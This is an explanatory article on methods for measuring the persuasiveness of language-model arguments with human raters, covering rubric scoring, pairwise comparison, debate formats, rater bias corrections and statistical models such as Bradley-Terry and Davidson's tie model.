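# Measuring the persuasiveness of arguments written by language models: head-to-head comparison and absolute scoring by human raters

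## What are people asked when they judge an argument written by a language model?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Language models can argue for or against almost any proposal, and AI companies, academics and regulators want to know how persuasive those arguments are. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change what someone thinks, believes or does by communicating with them and appealing to their ability to decide. Some researchers measure persuasiveness with other programs. Many ask human raters, whose answers mean different things depending on the question. These raters may be paid online participants, students or experienced debaters.

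### Four questions about one pair of arguments

In an invented example, the motion (the statement being debated) is "City buses should be free", and a language model has written a short argument for each side.

> For: A bus fare is a minor expense for an office worker but a significant one for a cleaner who crosses the city twice a day. Free buses would let people take jobs they now turn down because of the journey.

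> Against: Passengers will put up with a fare, but they go back to their cars when buses come late or not at all. A city that gives up its fares has less money to run more buses.

A researcher could put any of these questions to a rater:

1. How persuasive is the argument for free buses, from 1 to 5?
2. Which of the two arguments is more persuasive?
3. Which speech won the debate?
4. What do you now believe about making city buses free?

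The score, the choice and the verdict all record judged persuasiveness, which is how persuasive the rater says an argument is. The question about buses does not mention the arguments. A researcher who asks it before and after the rater reads an argument can measure belief change, which is the difference between the rater's two stated positions.

People's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness can differ from its effect on their beliefs. A taxi driver might give an argument for free buses 4 out of 5 and still oppose the idea as firmly as before, while a passenger might find the same text clumsy but come away a little more in favour. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2026), Noels, Rogiers and colleagues therefore count a change in belief, attitude or behaviour as direct evidence of persuasion and treat ratings of a message as a proxy.

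Real questionnaires vary more than the four questions above suggest. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked raters to score how persuasive a speech was in supporting its side, from 1 to 5. It separately asked for their attitude to the motion, with five answers from "Highly Against" to "Highly Support". *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) asked about quality instead, having raters say how far they agreed that a speech was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic".

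The wording closely follows the instructions that Slonim and colleagues gave human raters in their 2021 study of Project Debater, an IBM system that debated people.

The questions also differ in whether raters must report their own reaction or predict other people's. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) told raters to disregard their own opinion and say whether they would recommend an argument to a friend who was preparing a speech. They also showed raters pairs of arguments and asked which one "most people" would have preferred. A rater can find an argument unconvincing and still think it would convince others, so two studies that report "persuasiveness" may be measuring different things.

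### Scores, choices and agreement

Absolute scoring gives each argument a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Researchers usually supply a rubric, a written description of what each point means, to help raters use the scale in the same way. Wang and colleagues' rubric runs from "Poor" at 1 to "Compelling" at 5.

In a head-to-head comparison, also called a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two arguments and says which is more persuasive. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, showed raters two four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which Speaker A "presented the more persuasive arguments". Raters could also answer that the two were equally persuasive, and they then stated their confidence on a five-point scale. Allowing ties means that raters don't have to choose when they see no difference, but researchers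 must later decide how to count the ties.

Speaker A took the same political side in both excerpts. Most researchers who compare arguments take this precaution. The bus example above lacks it, so a rater who wants free buses may pick the argument in favor because they agree with its conclusion.

Several raters normally judge each item, and inter-rater agreement is the extent to which they give the same answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters agree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a human check in which pairs of raters agreed on the more persuasive argument 56% of the time, six percentage points above the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a common alternative, corrects for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

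Robinson and colleagues had seven raters judge each pair and found agreement between raters (alpha) of 0.188. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) found an alpha of 0.56 when three raters compared short justifications that models had written for preferring one argument to another. Robinson and colleagues argue that low agreement is to be expected because people differ in their beliefs and tastes in style. That is plausible, but alpha alone cannot establish it, because careless raters would also lower alpha.

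### The three-stage debate

Some researchers have models argue against each other, or against people, in a formal debate. The Pro side speaks for the motion and the Con side against it. Wang and colleagues use a simplified form of the Oxford style of public debate, with three stages:

- In the opening, each side has four minutes to present its main claims.
- In the rebuttal, each side has another four minutes to attack the opponent's claims and defend its own.
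- In the closing, each side sums up in two minutes.

The debate lasts 20 minutes, and raters hear it as audio, with a transcript if they want one. They may judge a single stage or the whole debate.

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three stages, called constructive arguments, rebuttals and summary statements, but its rules on order are stricter. Con prepares its constructive argument without seeing Pro's. Pro goes first in the rebuttals and Con goes first in the summaries, so that neither side always has the advantage of the last word.

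The two teams define winning differently. Zhang and colleagues gave each debate to three judges with three to five years' experience of competitive debate. Each judge voted win, lose or tie, and the majority decided the result. Because the judges assessed the debating, this is a form of judged persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues measured belief change. Their audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side towards which more votes had moved won, a result they call an Opinion Shift Win. If two of ten listeners favour free buses at the start and four do at the end, the Pro side wins, although six listeners still do not support the motion.

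### Where the formats came from

Pairwise comparison and the before-and-after vote are both older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a mathematical model of pairwise comparison, which he called the law of comparative judgment. The before-and-after vote has a similarly long history. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (2015) traces the use of paper ballots at public debates to the early 20th century and reproduces an "audience shift ballot" from a debating union in Pittsburgh.

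Researchers in health communication had raters score messages for perceived effectiveness, which *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* defines as the subjective likelihood that a message will persuade. One instrument from that field, the Perceived Argument Strength Scale, has seven components, including whether the message is believable, whether it is convincing, and whether the reader agrees with it. Because agreement is included, the reader's opinion on the subject can affect the message's score.

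Computing research on judging arguments began with arguments written by people. For *Modeling Argument Strength in Student Essays*, Persing and Ng (2015) had six raters score 1,000 essays from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. A 4 meant a strong argument that "would convince most readers", and a 1 meant that the essay made no argument or that the reader often could not tell what the argument was. The raters were the most consistent of more than 30 applicants, but when two of them scored the same essay, they gave it the same score only 26% of the time. Their scores were within one point of each other on 89% of these essays, but close scores were likely even by chance because 714 of the 1,000 final scores were either 2.5 or 3.

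A year later, in *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych switched to comparison because they thought a rater's prejudices and beliefs could too easily affect a single score. They took comments from debate websites and formed 16,927 pairs, each with two comments on the same side of the same issue. Five raters judged each pair. They could prefer either comment or call them equally convincing, and had to write down a reason. In one pair, both comments supported compulsory physical education in schools. The first was badly spelled but gave a figure for deaths from lack of exercise, and the second complained about the children of rich parents. Four of the five raters preferred the first, mostly for its statistics or its point about health. The fifth called it a tie because they thought neither comment cited evidence. From the whole collection, Habernal and Gurevych concluded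 that people judge one argument better than another more consistently than they judge two arguments equal.

Toledo and colleagues, at IBM, then tried both formats on the same material. They collected about 6,300 short arguments and had raters judge each one separately by answering yes or no to the question about the friend's speech. An argument's score was the share of raters who said yes. Raters also compared 14,000 pairs of arguments, and the argument with the higher individual score won in 75% of them. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.1 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. The higher agreement on pairs is weaker evidence for comparison than it seems, because the team had picked pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, and raters agree more easily on clear differences.

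Researchers who study language models have largely adopted these formats. Elaraby and colleagues chose comparison for much the same reason as Habernal and Gurevych, while Wang and colleagues used scores, choices and before-and-after votes in one project.

### Who asks, and why

People who build debating systems want to know whether a new design argues better than the last one. Wang and colleagues compared their system, TreeDebater, with Agent4Debate, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues had built and tested against ten experienced human debaters.

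Researchers who study political influence want to know how the same abilities could affect public opinion. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues survey, judges chose whether a human's or a model's political argument was more convincing. In another, people rated political advertisements that a model had tailored to their personalities. Others measured support for a policy, such as a carbon tax, before and after people read a model's argument for it. Researchers have done similar work on vaccination, charitable giving and advertising.

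Safety evaluators study persuasiveness because a persuasive model could manipulate people or spread false claims. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assess. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before release. Human raters can do only part of this work, because nobody can ethically test whether a model can defraud volunteers. This is one reason automated tests have become more common.

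### Why there is no answer key

Raters' judgments of persuasiveness can't be checked against a correct answer, because an argument's persuasiveness depends on the reader as well as the text. The case about the cleaner's fare may move a reader who has done such a job and bore one who has not, and neither is mistaken. Wang and colleagues say competitive debate has "no ground-truth answer"; whoever sways the audience or the judges wins.

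Formal debate rules can't establish whether a rater has judged persuasiveness correctly. Robinson and colleagues ran their debates on a platform that declares a winner by rule, for instance when a speaker concedes the opponent's original claim or withdraws their own. All nine versions of the language models ranked above all 13 human debaters on judged persuasiveness, but under the formal rules the models did substantially worse and the humans were competitive. The rules determine who successfully defended a position within the game, so a rater can prefer the loser's speech without misjudging how persuasive it was.

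Researchers can still check whether raters are paying attention. Wang and colleagues included two attention checks and discarded the roughly 10% of responses that failed them. Habernal and Gurevych read the raters' written reasons and rejected 1,161 submissions, some for copied text and some because the rater had started arguing about the topic. Toledo and colleagues asked raters which side each argument was on, which has a right answer. Agreement on that question was 0.69, against 0.1 on the quality of the same arguments, so the raters had evidently read what they were judging. For pairs, the team had no answer key, so it used pairs on which at least 90% of raters had chosen the same winner as test questions, counted that winner as correct, and removed the judgments of raters who got 30% or more of them wrong.

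## How does a 1-to-5 persuasiveness score work?

Wang and colleagues tested TreeDebater with a five-point scale, an example of absolute scoring. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and offered $10 per case. After hearing a speech, each rater chose one of the levels below and could add a comment.

| Score | Label | What the speech is like |
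|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Little evidence, with poor organisation or a basic flaw in its logic; no awareness of the audience |
| 2 | Weak | Reasonable, but with at least one noticeable weakness |
| 3 | Moderate | Reasonable, with relevant evidence, a logical flow, a balanced emotional tone and basic awareness of the audience |
| 4 | Strong | Reasonable, with at least one impressive point |
| 5 | Compelling | Powerful evidence, effective counterpoints and a deep connection with the audience |

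This rubric combines evidence, organisation, tone and audience awareness in one number, so two speeches can get the same score for unrelated reasons. One rater gave an opening speech a 3, and praised its flow but wanted stronger evidence. Another gave a rebuttal a 3 and commented only that it was "too mean".

The levels also overlap. A speech for free buses might include a striking account of the cleaner's fares but never explain who will pay for the buses. A rater could give it a 4 for the impressive point, a 2 for the noticeable weakness, or a 3 as a compromise. Three raters could therefore agree about everything in the speech and still give it different scores, and a researcher who saw only the scores would think they disagreed about how persuasive it was.

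The description of a 5 includes effective counterpoints, but Pro speaks first and has no opposing speech to answer, so a rater who applies the description literally might never give Pro's opening a 5. In Wang and colleagues' full debates, each system argued each side once, so this would lower both systems' averages without favouring either.

### A score for each stage

For each full debate, three raters scored each side's opening, rebuttal and closing. The systems debated every motion twice, swapping sides. A system's opening score on one motion was therefore the mean of six scores, three for its opening as Pro and three as Con. Wang and colleagues then averaged these means across motions to get the published figure.

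Scoring each stage of a debate separately can show where a system is strong or weak, which a single score for the whole debate would not. For example, TreeDebater scored higher than Agent4Debate in the opening but lower in the rebuttal and closing when both ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.

However, the later scores aren't independent of the earlier ones. A system that opens with a weak claim may have to spend its rebuttal defending it. The same person also scores every stage and may carry an early impression forward. Wang and colleagues believe that when the systems ran on another language model, Gemini-2.0-flash, Agent4Debate's poor early speeches made raters more critical of it later. They did not test this separately, and a system that writes poor openings may also write poor closings.

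A second experiment avoided much of this problem. The team took a debate up to a chosen stage and had each system write the next speech, so both versions followed the same earlier speeches. Raters scored the two versions and chose the better one. This isolates skill at one stage, but it does not measure how well a system handles the consequences of its own opening speech.

### One overall score or several separate ones

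Researchers can write a single scale that tells raters how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make research decisions, such as which obstacle in a field to tackle next. Three raters, who all held or were studying for doctorates, scored 1,200 written answers from 1 to 7. They acted as sceptical reviewers and rated how willing they would be to adopt each answer's decision. The scale runs from "unusable" at 1, through "borderline" at 4, to "exceptional adopt" at 7.

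Under the instructions, raters had to judge each answer without comparing it with others, and give no credit merely for length, polish or confidence. Before choosing a score, they had to identify the answer's strongest support and its most decisive weakness. They were not to average subscores. An answer with an impressive point gets about 3 if it also has a major, unresolved weakness, and about 5 if its weakness is real but not decisive. TreeDebater's raters had no such guidance.

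Tian and colleagues averaged the three ratings and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. One answer received 6, 5 and 5, for a mean of 5.33. That is 72% of the way from 1 to 7, so the answer scored 0.72. Pairs of raters gave identical ratings 59% of the time and were within one point of each other 98.5% of the time. This agreement is unusually close, but the wording of the scale may explain only part of it, because the raters were specialists reading short research proposals. The scores that the team published for whole systems come from a program trained to predict the mean human rating, with an average error of 0.55 points on the seven-point scale.

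Raters can instead give separate scores, for example for logic and rhetoric. A speech that scores 5 for logic and 1 for rhetoric has the same mean as one that scores 3 for both, so researchers need the separate scores to tell them apart. To produce a single ranking, they must then decide how much each dimension counts.

Scores for different qualities may also be less independent than they seem. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries, most of them written by language models. Fifteen raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Summaries that scored high on one dimension tended to score high on the others. Some summaries may have been better than others in every respect, or each rater's general impression may have affected every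 score, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Some evidence suggests that a single score is easier to give. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, cites earlier research in which raters found overall scores more intuitive and tended to agree on them more. For the news summaries, however, raters agreed more on overall quality than on coherence, but slightly less than on factual accuracy. On a measure that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.47 for overall quality, 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy.

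Raters may also be stricter about some dimensions than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) allows for this by estimating how hard it is to get a high score on each dimension. If raters are stricter about logic than rhetoric, a system that averages 3.2 for logic and 4.1 for rhetoric is not necessarily weaker at logic. Comparing its logic score with another system's is safer.

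### What researchers assume when they average scores

The levels of a persuasiveness scale have an order but may not be evenly spaced, so statisticians call the scores ordinal data. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Researchers who average persuasiveness scores treat them as interval data, so a rise from 2 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5.

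TreeDebater's rubric gives little reason to think the steps between scores are equal. A speech might move from 2 to 3 by fixing one weakness, but to move from 4 to 5 it needs powerful evidence, effective counterpoints and a deep connection with the audience. Syiem and Velloso (2026) write in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that, on rating scales generally, people may move easily from 3 to 4 but reserve 5 for something exceptional.

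Uneven steps between scores can change which system has the higher mean. Suppose system A's two speeches get 2 and 5, while both of system B's get 4. B is ahead, with a mean of 4 against 3.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as the others, a 5 should count as 7, and A is ahead by 4.5 to 4 on the same ratings.

Whole-number scores can also rank two systems in the wrong order, even when the steps between scores are equal. Suppose raters round to the nearest whole number. System A's two speeches are both worth 3.4, so each gets a 3. System B's speeches are worth 3.6 and 2.6, so they get a 4 and a 3. B has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3, although A's speeches are better on average, 3.4 against 3.1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that rounding can reverse a preference this way only when the true difference is less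 than one point. In Wang and colleagues' full debates, the two systems' published averages always differed by less than one point.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested average scores on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an earlier language model. They expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, and had two other expectations about the human stories. Average scores on a five-point scale matched only two of the five expected preferences. When raters instead estimated how often they would prefer one source's stories to another's, the results matched all five. If the expectations were right, this suggests that averaging can hide differences that raters can see.

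Researchers often average these scores anyway. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on computer-generated text treated such scores as evenly spaced (interval data), and only one justified doing so. Researchers disagree about whether this is acceptable for scores added up across several related questions. For a single question like TreeDebater's, Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement against using statistical methods that assume even spacing.

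### Strict and lenient raters

Researchers who pool scores also assume that raters use the scale in the same way. A strict rater gives lower scores than other raters would to the same speeches, and a lenient rater gives higher ones. In the invented example below, both raters think system A's speeches are one point better than system B's. Each system has five speeches, and only one of the two raters scores each speech.

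| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater's score for each speech | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient rater's score for each speech | 5 | 4 |
| Speeches that the strict rater scores | 4 | 1 |
| Speeches that the lenient rater scores | 1 | 4 |
| Mean score | 3.4 | 3.6 |

System B gets the higher mean although both raters prefer system A. It wins because the lenient rater scored most of its speeches.

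Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found signs of this in the news summaries. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. By raw averages, the best summarisation system was T5, an older language model. After a statistical correction for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of those two models had received scores from a particularly strict rater who also kept to the middle of the scale. The new ranking is less certain than the differences between raters, because the team could not estimate one statistical model for all the systems and fitted a separate one to each. They call the work a proof of concept.

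In Wang and colleagues' study, the raters of a debate heard both systems, so a strict rater would lower both scores. The comparison between the underlying language models lacks this protection because DeepSeek and Gemini were used in separate sets of debates, on seven motions for DeepSeek and four for Gemini. The systems running on DeepSeek got higher scores, and the team concluded that DeepSeek argues better than Gemini. However, more lenient raters or easier motions could have produced the same gap.

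### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to centre the scores by subtracting each rater's average from every score they gave. In the example above, the strict rater's average is 2.8 and the lenient rater's is 4.2. After centring, system A averages 0.32 and system B averages −0.32, so A correctly ranks ahead of B.

Both raters saw a one-point difference between the systems, but the gap after centring is only 0.64. The strict rater scored mostly arguments from the better system, which raised that rater's average, so centring removed part of the real difference along with the strictness. If the strict rater had scored only system A and the lenient rater only system B, both systems' centred scores would average zero. A centred score such as 0.32 also no longer corresponds to a rubric label such as "moderate" or "strong".

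Centring also does not correct for differences in how widely raters spread their scores. Some raters, for example, rarely leave the middle of the scale. To adjust for this, researchers can divide each rater's centred scores by their standard deviation, which is called z-scoring. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that z-scoring does not fix uneven steps between points on the scale and may not make different people's scores comparable.

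A more direct solution is for every rater to score both systems. In the example, system A would average 4 and system B would average 3, which preserves the full one-point difference. Steen and Markert (2021) used this design for news summaries in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They divided 100 articles into 20 blocks of five. Each block had its own three raters, who scored all five summaries of every article in it, so 60 people took part in each task.

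This takes more of each rater's time, which matters more for a 20-minute debate than for a summary. It can also make the scores less absolute, because a rater who has just given one speech a 4 may score the next by comparing the two. Tian and colleagues' instructions were meant to prevent such comparisons.

Ordinal regression is a statistical method that deals with uneven steps. It assumes that each rater has an unobserved, continuous impression of a speech and that cutpoints divide this impression into the available scores. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, which need not be evenly spaced. With a term for each rater's leniency, the model is:

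P(score ≤ k) = F(cₖ − s − r)

The left side is the probability that a speech gets a score of k or lower. cₖ is the cutpoint between k and the next score, s is the system's persuasiveness, and r is the rater's leniency. F gives the share of an assumed distribution, often a bell curve, that lies below a given value.

Suppose an average rater gives one system a 1 for 10% of its speeches and a 2 for another 15%. If s and r are both zero, the first cutpoint on the bell curve is −1.28 and the second is −0.67. For a second system with s = 0.5, the model predicts a 1 for about 4% of speeches, and a 1 or 2 for about 12%. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints, the systems' persuasiveness and the raters' leniency together from the scores.

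The standard model introduces the assumptions that impressions follow the chosen distribution and that a better system shifts them by the same amount at every cutpoint. A system that turns many 2s into 3s but never receives a 5 may violate the second assumption. Researchers can relax it, but this makes the model more complicated. The results are also harder to interpret, because 0.5 on the unobserved scale doesn't correspond to any label in the rubric.

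The benefit of ordinal regression may be modest. Syiem and Velloso used it to reanalyse ratings from a study of virtual-reality training in which a conventional analysis had found no differences in workload between training methods. They found two differences, but they had made 27 comparisons (three methods against a fourth on each of nine questions), and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

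Ignoring who gave each score is riskier. Steen and Markert simulated systems of equal quality and applied standard statistical tests that treated every score as independent, even when the same person had given many of them. The tests found false differences up to eight times as often as they should have. Stage scores carry the same risk, since three scores from one person listening to one debate are not independent. Readers often cannot check for this problem, because only 26 of the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed fully described how the researchers had assigned raters to texts.

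Researchers can separate a rater's strictness from a system's quality only if the raters' work overlaps. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per text. Steen and Markert found that, for comparing systems on a fixed budget, scoring more summaries once each is better than scoring the same summaries repeatedly. The two recommendations are partly compatible, because raters can overlap by scoring different systems' texts on the same subject.

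Detecting small differences takes many scores in either case. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a study with 100 texts would need at least ten ratings of each text to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is equivalent to 0.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

### When both arguments are poor

Absolute scores can show that two arguments are both poor, which a head-to-head comparison can't. Suppose one pair of arguments averages 1.4 and 1.6 while another averages 4.4 and 4.6. A head-to-head comparison might produce a narrow win in each case, but a safety evaluator would be much more concerned about the second pair. Absolute scores also let researchers set a threshold in advance, or compare a new system with an old one without rerunning the old one, provided the raters are equally strict.

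The level of a score still depends on who gives it. In *Debatable Intelligence*, human raters and an automated judge, the language model Qwen-2.5-72B, ranked speeches from different sources in a similar order. Both gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 out of 5. But for speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the automated judge's average was about 1.5, and the human average was almost two points higher.

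## How do head-to-head judgments become a ranking?

Head-to-head comparison doesn't require raters to agree on what a 3 or a 4 means. A strict rater and a lenient rater may score the same speech two points apart but still both prefer it to another speech. The comparisons produce a list of choices between pairs of texts, however, and researchers have to make several decisions to turn that list into a ranking of systems.

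### Building a pair

The two arguments in a pair should differ only in what the researcher wants to compare. Researchers match the motion and the side, and they limit differences in length because a longer argument has room for more points. Habernal and Gurevych used only comments of 10 to 110 words, and shuffled the order within each pair in case raters favoured the first or second argument shown.

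*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) matched its pairs more closely. The researchers asked language models to rewrite short texts, such as news excerpts and appeals for donations, to sound more or less persuasive at about the same length. Raters then compared each original with its rewrite. The models still tended to lengthen texts when asked to make them more persuasive and shorten them when asked to make them less persuasive. The difference in length had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the raters' judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Raters may have rewarded length itself, or the models may have made texts longer by adding persuasive phrases.

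Close matching also narrows what a comparison can measure. Debaters deserve credit for finding better claims, but comparing two wordings of the same claim doesn't measure that skill.

For a rebuttal or a closing, the earlier speeches also matter. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in their single-stage experiment by having both systems continue the same debate. Robinson and colleagues' excerpts came from different debates with different opponents, so a speaker who happened to face a weak opponent could look more persuasive. The team used six pairs of excerpts for every two debaters, which reduces the effect of such luck but doesn't eliminate it.

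### What the rater can answer

In a forced choice, the rater must pick one argument. Raters who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses push each argument's win rate towards 50%. If raters can also call the arguments equal, the researcher records wins, ties and losses.

In a graded comparison, raters also say how large the difference is. Pauli and colleagues asked raters to choose the text with more persuasive language and say whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. They offered no neutral answer and told raters to use "marginally" when they could barely choose. They then converted the answers to scores from −3 to 3, with no zero, and averaged three raters' scores for each of 2,697 pairs.

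An average near zero can mean that raters disagree sharply, as with ratings of 3, −1 and −2 (average 0), or that none of them sees much difference between the arguments, as with ratings of 1, 1 and −1 (average 0.33). A researcher needs the separate ratings to tell these cases apart.

Agreement on Pauli and colleagues' graded scale (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, compared with 0.188 in Robinson and colleagues' study. The graded scale probably explains little of that gap. Pauli and colleagues used rewriting instructions meant to create a difference in every pair, and they asked raters about persuasive style, which they explicitly separate from whether an argument is convincing. They also replaced 15.9% of the ratings because agreement between raters fell below a required minimum or raters failed attention checks.

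A comparison can also cover a whole debate, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Agent4Debate. This captures how well a system's speeches work together, but it yields only one result per debate and can't show which stage decided it. Taking the majority vote of the study's three judges also leaves out how divided they were, since a two-to-one vote gives the same winner as a unanimous one. The ranking method partly restores this information by giving a unanimous result about 1.3 times the weight of a two-to-one split. Judges agreed about 73% of the time, on a measure that counted ties as agreement.

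### Three win rates from one record

Suppose raters compare system A with system X 100 times. A wins 45 comparisons, ties 27 and loses 28. Its win rate could be any of these:

- 45%, if the researcher divides wins by all comparisons (45/100).
- 58.5%, if each tie counts as half a win (45 + 13.5 = 58.5 out of 100).
- 61.6%, if the researcher drops the ties (45/73).

A reader who sees only "45%" may conclude that A usually loses, although A wins far more often than it loses. X's win rate, calculated the same way, is 28%.

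The choice can also change which system ranks first. In the invented records below, systems A, B and C each face system X 100 times.

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins out of all | Ties as half-wins | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 27 | 28 | 45% | **58.5%** | 61.6% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | **50%** | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| C | 20 | 75 | 5 | 20% | 57.5% | **80%** |

Each method ranks a different system first. System B benefits when ties earn no credit but stay in the total, because it rarely ties. System C benefits when the researcher drops the ties, but its 80% is then based on only 25 comparisons. A published win rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the number of ties and how they were counted.

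### From win rates to strengths

Win rates are easy to compare when every system has faced the same opponents equally often. Otherwise, a mediocre system can get a high win rate by facing weak opponents. The usual solution is to estimate a latent strength for each system, an unobserved number that predicts how often raters will prefer it.

The most common method is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If systems A and X have strengths a and x, the model is:

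P(A beats X) = a / (a + x)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so we can set X's strength to 1. Excluding ties, A won 45 of 73 comparisons with X. This result is most probable if A's strength is 45/28, or about 1.61, because A's predicted win rate, 1.61/(1.61 + 1), then equals its observed rate of about 62%.

The model is more useful with more systems because researchers can use it to predict the results of comparisons that no rater has made. Suppose X beats another system, Y, twice as often as it loses, and no rater has compared A with Y. A is 1.61 times as strong as X, and X is twice as strong as Y, so A should be about 3.2 times as strong as Y and win 76% of their comparisons.

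Bradley-Terry has no place for ties. Researchers often give each side half a win, as Robinson and colleagues did for drawn debates. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the model to include ties directly. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set it out, the chances of the three outcomes are in these proportions:

- A wins: a
- X wins: x
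- Tie: d√(ax)

The new number, d, describes how common ties are. It is possible to fit the model to A's record by hand:

1. Wins and losses are in the proportion a to x, so the strength ratio is again 45/28, or about 1.61.
2. Ties are in the proportion d√(ax), so d = 27/√(45 × 28) = 27/35.5, or about 0.76.
3. As a check, with x = 1 the three proportions are 1.61, 1 and 0.96. They add up to 3.57, which gives 45% wins, 28% losses and 27% ties.

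Two equally strong systems would tie with probability d/(2 + d), which here is about 28%.

The 27 ties do not affect the strength ratio. A would still be 1.61 times as strong as X if the record contained 2,700 ties, although most people would then call the systems nearly equal. Ties do affect the strengths when several systems share a single value of d. Firth and colleagues note that if every system has faced every other equally often, the model ranks them exactly as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same order.

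The older Rao-Kupper model treats ties differently. It adds a threshold, t, so that a system wins only if its advantage is large enough to notice:

P(A beats X) = a / (a + tx)

It gives a strength ratio of 1.45 instead of 1.61 when fitted to the same record, with t at about 1.77. Both models reproduce the 45 wins, 27 ties and 28 losses exactly, so this record can't show which is right. A special model for ties doesn't always do better than a simple rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which ranks computer algorithms, found that Davidson's model fitted the data worse than simpler treatments such as half-wins, which surprised the researchers.

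Published rankings often put strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead usually means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking by human judges, the best version of Agent4Debate led the human debaters by 34 points. On the usual scale, that corresponds to winning about 55% of debates that don't end in a tie. The team rated the humans as a single group, which ranked above four of the seven versions of Agent4Debate.

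Researchers can also estimate a strength for each individual argument. The research group Webis (2020) turned 42,000 pairwise judgments into quality scores for 1,271 arguments. These scores come from comparisons within the collection, though they may resemble absolute scores. The best argument in a poor collection will still get a high score.

### What a tie means

If the only alternative to choosing an argument is "equally persuasive", raters will give that answer both when they find the two arguments equally persuasive and when they can't tell which is better. They may be unable to tell because the difference is too small to notice, or because one argument has better evidence and the other a more moving story.

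When a rater judges two arguments equal, it is reasonable to give each half a win, because this brings the systems' estimated strengths closer together. This is harder to justify when the rater was confused or had stopped paying attention, since the answer then gives little information about either argument. But dropping every uncertain answer also loses information, because raters are more likely to be unsure when the real difference is small.

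Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that ties may come from uncertainty. The confidence ratings they collected could help identify those ties, since a rater who is "very confident" in a tie probably considers the arguments equal, while one who is "very unsure" probably cannot tell. Their ranking does not use these ratings, and as they describe the calculation, it is based only on the raters who stated a preference.

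Ties also don't combine reliably. Raters may judge A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examined comparisons of search results in groups of three. Clear preferences were consistent with one another over 90% of the time, but judgments in groups with at least two ties were consistent only 32% of the time.

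A tie may also reflect the task more than the systems. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, including ties, with an average relative gain of 0.5% to 3%. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, and had almost no connection with how close the two models' ratings were.

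This need not contradict Davidson's model, in which ties are most likely between equal systems but become only slightly less likely as the gap in strength grows. With d at 0.76, equal systems tie 28% of the time, and a system three times as strong as its opponent still ties 25% of the time. The finding about easy questions matters more for debates. On a motion with one obvious argument, two systems may both make it and tie, whatever their general ability. Researchers can check for this by comparing the share of ties across motions.

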